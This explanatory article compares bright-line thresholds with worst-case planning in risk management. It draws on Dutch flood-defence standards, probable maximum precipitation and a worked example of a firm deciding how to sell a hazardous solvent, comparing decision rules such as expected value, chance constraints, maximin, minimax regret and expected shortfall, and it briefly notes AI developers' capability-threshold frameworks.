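# Bright-line capability thresholds and worst-case planning in risk management

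## What a bright line and a worst-case plan are

In risk management, a bright line is a limit fixed in advance that triggers a stated response, without weighing costs at the moment of decision. Worst-case planning means choosing or designing an action based on how it performs in the most severe scenario considered, regardless of how likely that scenario is. People use both when a harm would be rare and very large, and when they don't want to argue each time about how much protection is enough. Governments have long applied them to dams, levees, toxic chemicals and nuclear plants. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have written similar rules for their own products.

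Take a town that needs a flood wall. One official requires that the chance of a flood in any year stay below 1 in 10,000. Her engineers estimate how often the sea reaches each height and how likely the wall is to give way there, and combine the two. If the answer comes out above 1 in 10,000 the wall fails, and nobody may plead the price of strengthening it. A second official pays no attention to frequencies. He has his engineers work out the largest flood that the local sea and weather could produce, and he builds for that. The two may well order walls of the same height, but they treat new evidence differently. Fifty calm winters added to the record would lower her estimate, while he would change his plan only if someone persuaded him that the sea could do more, or less, than he had supposed. (Decision theorists call her rule a chance constraint. His is a relative of maximin, the rule that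 picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.)

Both officials have real counterparts. Since January 2017, the Dutch Water Act has set a maximum yearly probability of flooding or failure for each of 234 stretches of levee, dam and dune, according to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017). American dam engineers have more often worked like the second official. For dams whose failure would be intolerable, the US Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1165-2-1* (1999) prescribes the "probable maximum flood". Engineers start with the greatest rainfall they think physically possible over the river basin, then choose the assumptions about snowmelt, runoff and the river channel that produce the largest flood reasonably possible.

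Both procedures can also be used to design a single wall. After a storm surge killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government set up the Delta Commission. *Dutch dikes, and risk hikes* (2004), from the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, sets out the commission's reasoning. The commission calculated that if every contributing factor had peaked together that night, the sea at Hoek van Holland would have stood 5 metres above the Dutch reference level, compared with 3.85 metres in the actual flood. Based on flood records, the yearly chance of such a level was about 1 in 10,000. The commission also compared the cost of stronger defences with the losses they would avert, which pointed to a much stricter standard for Central Holland, a yearly chance of flooding of 8 in a million. Because the cost-benefit estimates were so uncertain, it settled on 1 in 10,000 for the water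 level, counting on the dikes to have some strength in reserve.

### When the weighing happens

Someone who draws a bright line still weighs costs, only earlier. The Dutch figures came out of two calculations. One begins with a single person, whose yearly chance of dying in a flood may not exceed 1 in 100,000 anywhere behind the levees. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection gives the formula that turns this into a demand on the levee:

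yearly chance of death = yearly chance of flooding × share of people who die in a flood × share who have not left in time

In a small, deep polder (reclaimed land well below the water outside), a flood would kill about one in ten of the people still there. If nobody leaves beforehand, the limit on levee failures is once every 10,000 years on average. If nine in ten people can leave, the limit is once every 1,000 years.

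In the other calculation, economists looked for the level of protection that minimized the sum of building costs and remaining expected damage, counting each death at €6.7 million. For most stretches, the stricter of the two results became the basis of the standard. The standard was based on individual protection for about a third of them.

After that, the figures stay fixed in the Act until a review that takes place every twelve years, even if the discount rate and growth forecasts behind them change. A water authority cannot use a change in interest rates to justify a levee that falls short of the standard.

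A firm standard can become outdated. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency found in 2004 that the value of the property behind the dikes had grown sixfold in forty years, while the standards were still based on the 1960 analysis. The agency concluded that even if the old level had been the economic optimum for Central Holland, it no longer was. Engineers are still working on how to revise such standards, and den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok (2025) look for a practical method in *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences*.

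### Floors and triggers

The term "bright line" covers two kinds of rule. A floor is a limit that nobody may ever breach. A trigger is a point at which a stated response becomes mandatory, and only failing to give that response breaks the rule.

Dutch law sets both a trigger and a floor for each stretch of levee. The trigger is called the "alert value". When the periodic inspection finds a flood probability above it, the managers must inform the minister, and the stretch meets one of the conditions for a subsidy. The floor is called the "lower threshold" and is the highest probability of flooding or failure that the law allows. ("Lower" refers to safety, so a stretch might have an alert value of 1 in 3,000 a year and a lower threshold of 1 in 1,000.) Levees weaken with age and a changing climate raises the load on them, so their safety slowly declines from the alert value towards the lower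 threshold. The gap between the two is meant to give engineers time to strengthen the levee before it reaches the floor.

A legislator who sets only a floor won't hear about a weak levee until it becomes unlawful, when fixing it will still take years of construction. Setting only a trigger requires people to act but doesn't limit how bad things may get in the meantime. Much confusion about bright lines comes from mistaking one for the other, such as treating a trigger as proof that disaster is near or a floor as the moment to start preparing.

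Calling a limit a floor does not ensure that anyone stays above it. In 2004 about half of the main Dutch flood defences met the legal standard and 15 per cent did not. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency reported that there was too little information to judge the remaining 35 per cent. The government had repeatedly postponed the deadline for compliance. The figures are old and refer to the standards used before 2017, but the 35 per cent shows a problem that the officials in the illustration did not face, which is that a limit can be precise while nobody knows whether a given levee meets it.

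### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theorists use "risk" for situations in which people know the probabilities, as with dice, and "uncertainty" for those in which people do not know the probabilities or dispute them. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921. Everyday speech is looser, and the term "risk management" covers both. Flood engineers often define a risk as a probability multiplied by the damage.

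High water is only partly a case of risk, even though people have measured it for a long time. The records cover perhaps a hundred years, while a standard may concern a level that the sea reaches once in 10,000 years, so statisticians have to extend the curve far beyond the measurements. The ground under the levee adds more uncertainty, because engineers take soil samples dozens or even hundreds of metres apart and must guess what lies between.

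How much this troubles the first official depends on how she interprets probability. On the frequentist view, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over a long series of identical trials. Nobody can observe the true figure for a levee, so she can never conclude with certainty that the levee meets the standard. On the Bayesian view, a probability measures how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows. She can then always get an answer, though another expert may give her a different one. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection explains that Dutch practice follows the Bayesian view, and gives the example of a newly built dam. Once the reservoir has filled and the dam has held, engineers judge a breach much less likely than before, although the dam itself has not changed. A limit on probability is therefore partly a limit on how uncertain engineers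 can be about a levee, and a levee manager can sometimes meet it by drilling more boreholes.

Suppose two competent engineers estimate the yearly chance of flooding at 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 5,000. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the wall passes on the first estimate and fails on the second. Sharing data and seeking second opinions will narrow such gaps where data exist.

This is why the choice between the two officials' methods matters most under uncertainty. If everyone knew that the largest possible flood came once in 10,000 years, either official could translate the other's requirement into their own terms, and they would only have to argue about how much safety is worth. When the probabilities are unknown, the two can go wrong in different ways. She relies on an estimate that may be far too low, and decades may pass before anyone finds out. He avoids that estimate, but he needs to know how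 large a flood is possible.

### The worst case that someone chose

American engineers have designed dams and nuclear plants for more than 75 years around "probable maximum precipitation", officially defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area in a given time. *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), by a committee of the US National Academies, concluded that there is no compelling case for an upper bound on rainfall and that storms have exceeded the estimated maximum.

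The method depends on judgement. Meteorologists take the greatest storms in a catalogue of past events and decide how far from its actual location each could have happened. They place each storm over the basin and multiply its rain by the ratio of the most moisture the air could have held to the moisture it did hold. In mountains they also correct for terrain. The decision about where a storm could have happened usually matters most. Engineers planning flood works in Ohio after a disaster in 1913 left out a North Carolina storm of July 1916, which had far more rain than any other in their catalogue, arguing that "such storms cannot cross the mountain barrier". The National Academies committee thought this reasonable, and also a good example of how subjective the procedure is. A Pennsylvania storm in 1942 brought record rainfall, which somebody measured in a mason jar. For much of the eastern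 United States, the official maximum depends heavily on how far meteorologists are willing to move that storm.

Estimates of a true physical limit would not change much from one study to the next. The National Academies committee found that estimates for the eastern states rose by 10 to 30 per cent between 1947 and 1978, and that later estimates for Colorado and New Mexico were up to 62 per cent lower than earlier ones. Similarly, by 2004 instruments at several places on the Dutch coast had recorded waves at least as high as those in the extreme scenarios for which engineers had designed the defences.

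In practice, a worst case is the worst outcome that someone judged worth considering. Official definitions reflect this judgment in the word "reasonably". In the American Meteorological Society's glossary, *Probable maximum flood* refers to the most severe combination of conditions "reasonably possible" in a region. *Standard project flood*, the entry for a milder design flood, refers to conditions "reasonably characteristic" of the region. Both are worst cases, but a town could end up with a different flood wall depending on which one it used.

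British emergency planners make the cut-off explicit. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* sets out a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each danger, meaning its worst plausible form after planners discount highly unlikely variations. Under a government method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the official responsible for each risk specifies the scenario, which must be "challenging yet plausible". The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) does the same for threats to health and then estimates how likely the scenario is within five years. Planners thus use probability to decide which outcomes to consider, although ranking options by their worst outcome does not formally involve probability.

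The National Academies committee wants American practice to be equally open. It would redefine the maximum as a rainfall with an extremely low yearly chance of being exceeded, and it estimates that this chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million for the present figures. The difference matters because the country has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, and at 1 in 10,000 roughly two of them would face catastrophic failure in an average year. The committee thinks society should decide which number to accept.

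### Why AI developers adopted thresholds

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is trained on enormous amounts of text and other data, and it can write, reason, produce software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Its abilities emerge in training rather than being added one by one, so developers have to test the model to find out what it can do. Some abilities could do grave harm, and the usual examples are helping to make biological weapons and breaking into computer networks. There is no long record from which to estimate how often such harm will occur, but developers can examine the model itself. From 2023 on, beginning with Anthropic and OpenAI, several developers published frontier AI safety frameworks, documents that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Most of these frameworks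 use capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability that trigger specified safeguards or a halt when a model reaches them. Thresholds let a company keep working without costly protections against dangers that no model yet posed, while promising to have those protections ready when one did. The company could also make that promise early, before a finished product and a competitor's launch date made it harder to keep.

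### What a person choosing a rule must settle

Whether the rule is for a wall or a model, the person choosing it first needs to know what each approach would select given the same options and facts, because the two often agree and the choice matters only where they differ. The person also needs to know which approach suits the hazard, which depends on how far the probabilities can be trusted, whether people could recover from the worst outcome, and what they would give up to prevent it. Regulators have tried both approaches for decades, so it is worth finding out what went wrong before writing a new rule.

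Someone writing a threshold for an AI model must next decide which ability it describes, whose misuse of that ability it is meant to prevent, and which safeguards it requires. They must also ask how anyone will tell that a model has crossed the threshold, since tests can miss some of a model's abilities, and whether the developer will then do what it promised. One needs all of these answers to judge how much a given bright line already relies on worst-case thinking, how much a given worst-case plan already relies on drawing lines, and whether the choice between them still makes a difference.

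## How each rule picks an option

A firm with a hazardous product, such as an industrial solvent, may sell it openly, sell it with safeguards (for example, supplying only trained buyers) or withhold it. The result depends on which of three states of the world holds, and the firm has to choose before it finds out. The table shows the probability of each state and the net benefit of each option in that state, in millions of euros. Net benefit includes harm to other people as well as profit.

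| | No trouble (probability 0.9) | Accident (0.099) | Catastrophe (0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell openly | 100 | −50 | −10,000 |
| Sell with safeguards | 80 | 40 | −2,000 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two people can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about what the firm should do, because their rules may use different parts of it. In the formulas below, b(x, s) is the net benefit of option x in state s, and p(s) is the probability of s.

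### Expected value

The most familiar rule is to weight each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

choose the x with the largest Σ p(s) × b(x, s)

Open sale comes to 90 − 4.95 − 10 = 75.05, and sale with safeguards comes to 72 + 3.96 − 2 = 73.96. Withholding comes to 0, so the firm sells openly. The mathematician Abraham Wald set out a general form of this rule for statisticians, who usually count losses and so look for the smallest average loss. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he accepted the result as optimal for anyone who knows the probabilities.

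Open sale beats sale with safeguards by only 1.09 if the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The two options tie if that chance is about 1 in 880 and the other two probabilities shrink in proportion, and the firm could hardly tell 1 in 880 from 1 in 1,000 by watching its product. Sale with safeguards is best between about 1 in 880 and 1 in 27, and above that the firm should withhold the product.

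Someone who uses expected value also treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 as equivalent to a certain fee of 10. A firm that disagrees can replace the net benefits with utilities, numbers that express how much each outcome matters to it. If the firm counts catastrophic losses 14 per cent more heavily than other money, it will choose the safeguards. It would have to count them 38 times as heavily to choose withholding.

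### A limit on the chance of a loss

Suppose a regulator, or the firm's own board, decides that a loss above 10 may have a probability of at most 1 per cent. This is a chance constraint, the rule that the official with the 1-in-10,000 limit applied to her flood wall. Combined with expected value, it reads:

choose the x with the largest Σ p(s) × b(x, s), among those for which Pr(loss above 10) ≤ 0.01

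Open sale fails because an accident and a catastrophe would each cause a loss of more than 10, and their combined probability is 10 per cent. Selling with safeguards passes because only a catastrophe would cause a loss that large, and its probability is 0.1 per cent. Withholding also passes but brings no gain, so the firm sells with safeguards.

Chance-constrained programming comes from operations research, the mathematical study of planning. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented it as a way to plan over time under uncertainty, with an industrial example. If a requirement must be met in every possible state, there may be no plan that meets it, or only a ruinously expensive one. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) therefore allowed a plan to miss a requirement up to a stated probability,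 and left open what the planner should maximize within that limit. Wald had already noted another use for such limits, which is that a statistician may want to cap the probability of one kind of error when it could kill people and the other errors would only lose money. With the cap, the statistician doesn't have to measure lives and money on one scale.

Open sale failed because of the accident, which costs 50 and has a probability of 9.9 per cent. The catastrophe alone, at 0.1 per cent, would have been well within the limit. If the firm reduced the accident loss from 50 to 10, open sale would pass and its expected value would rise to 79.01. The firm would then sell openly, although the catastrophe would be just as likely and would still cost 10,000.

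The size of a loss beyond the line also has no effect on whether an option passes. Suppose the firm learns that a catastrophe with safeguards would cause a loss of 200,000 instead of 2,000. The probability of a loss above 10 is still 0.1 per cent, so the safeguarded product still passes. If the firm then compares expected values, it will find that withholding is now better, because the expected value of selling with safeguards has fallen to −124.04. But it would still sell with safeguards at any catastrophic loss up to 75,960. A regulator who only checks whether a product meets the limit does not compare expected values.

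### Safety first

The economist A. D. Roy proposed a related rule for investors in "Safety First and the Holding of Assets", which appeared in Econometrica's *Volume 20, Issue 3* (1952). Roy's investor names a disaster level d, such as the point of bankruptcy, and makes the chance of falling below it as small as possible:

choose the x with the smallest Pr(b(x, s) < d)

With d at −10, the chances are 10 per cent for open sale, 0.1 per cent with safeguards and zero for withholding, so the firm withholds. It would not accept the 0.1 per cent chance for any expected gain, however large. Safety first can also favour selling. If the firm has debts and will go bankrupt unless it earns at least 20, withholding makes bankruptcy certain, and selling with safeguards becomes the safest choice.

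Investors often simplify the calculation by assuming that returns follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and picking the option with the largest value of (mean − d) ÷ standard deviation. The shortcut works badly for a hazard like this one. With safeguards, the mean is 73.96 and the standard deviation is about 67, so a normal distribution would put the chance of losing more than 10 at roughly 10 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent in the table.

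### What a fixed limit costs

An investor with a fixed limit on the probability of ruin will not accept a slightly higher probability, however large the gain. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, pointed out that this conflicts with two axioms of expected utility theory, continuity and independence. Continuity implies that a large enough gain can make up for a small enough increase in the chance of a bad outcome. Independence implies that someone who prefers one option to another should also prefer it to a lottery between the two.

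The solvent firm can violate the independence axiom by using a lottery to choose between options. Suppose it sells openly with probability 1/11 and with safeguards otherwise. Its chance of a loss above 10 is then 1/11 of 10 per cent plus 10/11 of 0.1 per cent, or exactly 1 per cent, so the lottery passes. The lottery's expected value is 74.06, higher than the 73.96 from the safeguards alone. The firm would therefore rank the safeguards above open sale, but a lottery between them above both.

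Arzac's remedy is to find the best option for every possible limit before choosing a limit. For the solvent, a limit below 0.1 per cent leads to withholding, a limit from 0.1 to just under 10 per cent leads to the safeguards, and a limit of 10 per cent or more leads to open sale. A board can then see that relaxing its limit from 1 to 10 per cent would gain 1.09, while tightening it below 0.1 per cent would lose 73.96.

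Arzac also drew on a result by the economist Harry Markowitz. If someone follows the axioms and judges options only by expected wealth and the probability of ruin, they must count money at face value and subtract a fixed penalty whenever the outcome falls below the line. The penalty is the same whether the outcome is a euro below the line or billions below it. Any penalty between about 11 and 73,960 would lead the solvent firm to choose the safeguards.

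*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* is harsher, calling the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" after reviewing its applications. The paper compares it with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner estimates the cost of correcting each bad outcome and includes that cost when comparing options. A larger disaster then makes an option look worse. However, the planner has to estimate the cost of a disaster, which someone who sets a limit on its probability may have been trying to avoid.

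### Maximin

Someone applying Wald's rule compares only the worst outcomes:

choose the x with the largest min b(x, s), taking the minimum over all states s

In the tutorial *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich calls these minimums the options' "security levels". They are −10,000 for open sale, −2,000 for sale with safeguards and 0 for withholding, so the firm withholds.

Wald wrote about losses, so his version of the rule is called minimax, and he allowed each "state" to be a probability distribution that might be the true one. His rule picks the option whose worst expected loss across those distributions is smallest. He thought this reasonable when the person choosing has no probabilities for the states, or when such probabilities exist but are unknown. Anyone who trusted the probabilities in the solvent table would, on his account, minimize the average loss and sell openly.

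If scientists revise the probability of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion, the expected value of open sale rises to about 85, but the three worst outcomes stay the same, so a firm using maximin still withholds. It would change its choice only if someone removed the catastrophe from the table, and would then sell with safeguards. Sniedovich stresses that the rule requires no information about likelihood and assumes only that the true state is one of those listed.

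A person using maximin also ignores every figure in a row except the lowest. In one of Sniedovich's examples with ten scenarios, one option yields 3 in all of them. Another yields 2 in one scenario and between 100 and 900 in the others, averaging about 450. Maximin selects the first option.

Wald proved that, under fairly weak conditions, the maximin choice also maximizes expected value under the least favourable probabilities, meaning those that make the expected value of the best available choice as low as possible. For the solvent, these are any probabilities that give both ways of selling an expected value below zero. If the accident and the untroubled state keep their relative odds, both fall below zero once the chance of a catastrophe exceeds about 3.7 per cent. A firm that withholds the solvent on maximin grounds therefore acts like one that maximizes expected value and believes a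 catastrophe is at least 37 times as likely as in the table.

In 1952 the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann proposed a compromise, which Sniedovich quotes. Their rule keeps only the options whose worst case is within a chosen distance of the best worst case available, then picks the one with the best average. The solvent firm can guarantee zero by withholding. It sells with safeguards if it tolerates a worst case up to 2,000 below that, but withholds if it tolerates only 1,000 below. Someone has to choose this distance, as with the limit in a chance constraint.

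### Minimax regret

Withholding has a cost that maximin does not count, namely the benefits the firm gives up if all goes well. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a way to include it in 1951. The regret of an option in a given state is the difference between its net benefit and that of the best option in that state:

regret(x, s) = (largest b(y, s) over all options y) − b(x, s)

choose the x with the smallest maximum regret

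The best results in the three states are 100, 40 and 0, which gives these regrets:

| | No trouble | Accident | Catastrophe | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell openly | 0 | 90 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sell with safeguards | 20 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Withhold | 100 | 40 | 0 | 100 |

The firm withholds again, this time because a regret of 100 is much smaller than one of 2,000. The rule can disagree with maximin when the benefits are larger. If the product were a medicine that brought 5,000 in the untroubled state when sold openly and 4,000 when sold with safeguards, withholding it would have a maximum regret of 5,000, compared with 2,000 for selling it with safeguards. A firm minimizing its maximum regret would sell with safeguards, while one using maximin would still withhold.

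Since the formula contains no probabilities, lowering the chance of a catastrophe to one in a billion changes nothing here either. With regret, adding an option nobody would choose can also change the decision. Suppose the firm could also sell the original solvent in a reckless way that brings 3,000 if there is no trouble, 0 in an accident and −10 million in a catastrophe. The maximum regret of this option is 10 million, so the firm rejects it. But the option raises the best result in the untroubled state to 3,000, which raises the regret of withholding to 3,000 and the maximum regret of the safeguards to only 2,920. The firm now sells with safeguards instead of withholding, although the results of those two options are unchanged.

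### The worst case over probabilities

A person can work with several sets of probabilities instead of trusting a single one or using none. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this approach its standard form in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published in a journal in 1989. The paper starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. People can win 100 dollars by correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many do not care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix.

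No single probability fits these choices. To prefer the known urn for a bet on black, a person must think that black has less than an even chance in the unknown urn. To prefer it for a bet on red, the person must think the same of red, and the two chances would then add up to less than one. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggested that such people have too little information to settle on one distribution. They consider a set of them, which the paper calls C, and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility:

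choose the x with the largest min Σ P(s) × u(b(x, s)), taking the minimum over all distributions P in C

Here u is the utility of an outcome. If someone thinks the share of black balls in the unknown urn could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, the lowest chance of winning a bet on either colour is 30 per cent, so the known urn, with its 50 per cent chance, is better.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person ranks options in this way if and only if their preferences satisfy five conditions. Three are standard in expected utility theory. The fourth is a weaker version of the independence axiom, which requires a preference between two options to hold only when both are mixed with the same sure thing. The fifth is uncertainty aversion, which means that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. A mixture can help with the unknown urn,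 for example, because tossing a coin to decide which colour to back gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

To apply this to the solvent, suppose experts put the chance of a catastrophe between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the other two states share the remaining probability in their original proportion, and utility equals net benefit. Both ways of selling have their lowest expected value at 1 in 100, about −16 for open sale and about 55 with safeguards, so the firm sells with safeguards. If the experts cannot rule out a chance of 1 in 20, the lowest expected value with safeguards drops to about −28, and the firm withholds the solvent.

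The choice therefore depends on which distributions C contains, and only the most pessimistic one for each option affects it. If C contains only the distribution in the table, the rule is the same as expected value and the firm sells openly. If C contains every possible distribution, including one that makes the catastrophe certain, the rule is ordinary maximin. The theorem shows that anyone who meets the conditions acts as if they had some such set, but not whether a regulator should include 1 in 20 in it.

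### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk, a measure that banks use, has the same weakness as the chance constraint. The 99 per cent value at risk of an investment is the smallest amount that its loss has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding over a set period, often a day. Allowing at most a 1 per cent chance of a loss above 10 is the same as requiring a 99 per cent value at risk of at most 10. For open sale of the solvent, the 99 per cent value at risk is 50, the cost of an accident. With safeguards it is −40, a gain of 40, and it would still be −40 if a catastrophe cost 200,000.

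Expected shortfall repairs this by averaging over the outcomes beyond the cut-off. To find it for the worst 1 per cent, the firm lists its outcomes from worst to best and takes them in order until their probabilities add up to 1 per cent. The catastrophe supplies 0.1 per cent and the accident state the other 0.9 per cent:

open sale: (0.001 × −10,000 + 0.009 × −50) ÷ 0.01 = −1,045

with safeguards: (0.001 × −2,000 + 0.009 × 40) ÷ 0.01 = −164

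Banks usually drop the minus sign and report a shortfall of 1,045 or 164. The next table lists these averages with the other measures and adds a row for the version of the safeguarded product whose catastrophe costs 200,000.

| | Expected value | Chance of a loss above 10 | 99% value at risk | Average of the worst 1% | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell openly | 75.05 | 10% | 50 | −1,045 | −10,000 |
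| Sell with safeguards | 73.96 | 0.1% | −40 | −164 | −2,000 |
| Safeguards, catastrophe costs 200,000 | −124.04 | 0.1% | −40 | −19,964 | −200,000 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A regulator who capped the shortfall at 200 would allow the safeguarded product and refuse the version with the 200,000 catastrophe. The cap is still a bright line, but it takes account of the size of the losses and, unlike maximin, their probability. If the probability of catastrophe were one in a billion, the worst 1 per cent of outcomes with safeguards would average a gain of almost 40. The choice of 1 per cent matters, since averaging over the worst 0.1 per cent gives the worst outcome itself, and averaging over all outcomes gives the expected value.

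Using expected shortfall makes the result depend more on the figures that are hardest to know. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and not 1 in 1,000, the average for the safeguards moves from −164 to about +20. The safeguarded product meets the 1 per cent limit on losses above 10 in either case. A bank can check its value at risk by counting the days on which it lost more than the stated amount, and it should find two or three in 250 trading days. To check an expected shortfall, it also needs to know how large the losses were on those days. A bank has few such losses to learn from, and the solvent firm may have none.

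## Deciding which rule to use

Given the same table of figures, a firm that maximizes expected value sells its solvent openly, a firm with a 1 per cent limit on losses above 10 adds safeguards, and a firm that follows maximin sells nothing. All three have calculated correctly, so the choice between the rules has to rest on something other than arithmetic. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have offered reasons for choosing in two largely separate debates. Defenders of worst-case planning mostly doubt the probabilities, while defenders of bright lines mostly doubt that people will judge well when they have to decide.

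### When the worst case should decide

The best-known defence of maximin comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, the revised edition of a book from 1971, imagines people who must agree on the basic institutions of their society without knowing how rich, talented or healthy they will be in it. He argued that they would compare societies by the position of the worst-off, as maximin implies. But he did not recommend the rule for everyday choices. He thought it reasonable when three conditions hold together:

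- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- The person choosing cares little about gains above what maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

Maximin ignores probabilities and any gains above the guaranteed minimum. Under these conditions that does little harm, because the probabilities are unreliable and the gains hardly matter. Whether the solvent firm meets the conditions depends on facts outside the table. If its figure of 1 in 1,000 for a catastrophe is a guess, it lacks reliable probabilities. It may well find a loss of 10,000 unacceptable. If it has a dozen other products, it might also care little about the 80 it would probably earn from selling with safeguards. A firm with the same payoffs but nothing else to sell would care a great deal about that 80, so it would not meet Rawls's conditions.

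In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) argues that maximin is irrational. He describes a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so someone following maximin must stay in New York, however safe the plane and however good the job. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street. Harsanyi attributes the problem to maximin's violation of the continuity axiom. Arzac found that fixed limits on the probability of ruin violate it too, so a defender of bright lines who raises this objection to maximin must also answer it.

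A follower of Rawls can answer that the New Yorker does not meet Rawls's conditions for using maximin, because airlines have accident records and the traveller cares very much about the better job. Harsanyi anticipated something like this and granted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when the expected utility of its choice is the highest available or close to it. He thought that expected utility is the better guide wherever the two rules differ substantially.

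However, one can only tell that it is unnecessary by knowing the probabilities. Under both maximin and expected value, the solvent firm should withhold if the chance of a catastrophe is above about 1 in 27. A firm that doesn't know whether the chance is 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000 can't tell whether the two rules agree. As a Bayesian, Harsanyi would tell the firm to calculate with its best guess. The disagreement is over whether a poor estimate is a better guide than none. A poor estimate can still be useful when all the plausible figures are on the same side of 1 in 27, and it is least useful when they are on both sides.

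Rawls replied to Harsanyi in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the institutions of a whole society. He was setting aside small-scale cases like Harsanyi's example of a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Giving priority to the worse-off patient would give the dying one a few more months and let the healthy one die. Harsanyi answered that a health service faces the same choice when it divides staff among several hundred thousand patients, and he asked at what number of people the principles of morality change. His answer seems right for risk management. Protecting a large city does not in itself make a flood wall a case for maximin, and the three conditions are a better test than the number of people affected.

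### The precautionary principle

Many health and environmental laws invoke the precautionary principle. Its mild form says that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protective measures, while its strong form treats that lack of certainty as a reason to take them. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union includes the principle in Article 191. Carter and Peterson quote an official description of it as a means of "rapid response in the face of a possible danger" to health or the environment, which they consider unhelpfully vague as a decision rule. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) reports that critics make the same complaint about current formulations in general. For example, an official who learns that a solvent might be dangerous still does not know how dangerous it must be or how good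 the evidence must be to justify action, or what action to take.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to supply the missing content in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), which treats precaution as maximin and limits it to cases that meet Rawls's three conditions. It also requires the outcomes considered to be realistic. Without that requirement, anyone could block a project by imagining a disaster, and someone else could block the precaution by imagining another. Like the British emergency planners, Gardiner therefore allows a rough judgement of likelihood.

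*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single principle captures what people mean by caution. It claims that a handful of precautionary practices in navigation together fit people's intuitions better, and that these practices cannot be ranked from weak to strong. For example, slowing down in fog and keeping well away from rocks are both cautious, but neither is a stronger version of the other. This is an objection to Gardiner's principle as a definition of precaution, but it matters less to someone deciding about a particular hazard. They can still use the principle's conditions to recognise one kind of case in which maximin is defensible, and handle other cases differently.

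### Doing nothing can also end badly

In *Laws of Fear* (2005) and *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that every option has a worst case, including inaction. A regulator who holds back a new medicine protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A principle that forbids whatever might cause a catastrophe can therefore forbid every available option and give no guidance.

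The solvent table assumed that withholding is safe in every state. Suppose instead that customers who cannot buy the solvent will buy an older product in the same chemical family from other firms. In the third state, the whole family proves highly toxic, and the harm from the older product is 3,000. The figures for selling stay the same.

| | No trouble | Accident | Catastrophe | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
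| Sell openly | 100 | −50 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Sell with safeguards | 80 | 40 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | −3,000 | −3,000 |

Maximin now selects selling with safeguards, because its worst outcome, a loss of 2,000, is less bad than the worst outcome of either other option. The choice switches as soon as withholding could lead to a loss of more than 2,000, however improbable the third state is.

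The example also shows the limits of Sunstein's objection. The objection defeats a principle that forbids any action with a possible catastrophe, since that principle would rule out all three rows. Maximin still yields a decision, because it compares the catastrophes. The objection does show how much a maximin decision depends on the list of outcomes. People tend to examine a new product closely and take the consequences of going without it for granted. A firm that left the older solvent out of its table would withhold its own product, believing it had chosen the safest course. Sunstein accepted a narrower principle against catastrophe under uncertainty, as long as planners also count the costs and dangers of the precautions.

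### Catastrophes that dominate the average

Planners can focus on extreme outcomes and still use probabilities. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that expected value can depend almost entirely on the worst outcomes when the distribution of losses is fat-tailed, meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger.

Suppose a loss of 10,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each larger loss is ten times the size of the one before and a tenth as likely. Each loss then adds 10 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If each larger loss were only a hundredth as likely as the one before, the losses would add 10, 1, 0.1 and so on, and the total would stay close to 11. An analyst who counted only the first few losses would underestimate the expected loss slightly in this second case, where the tail is thin, but by an unlimited amount in the first,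 where it is fat.

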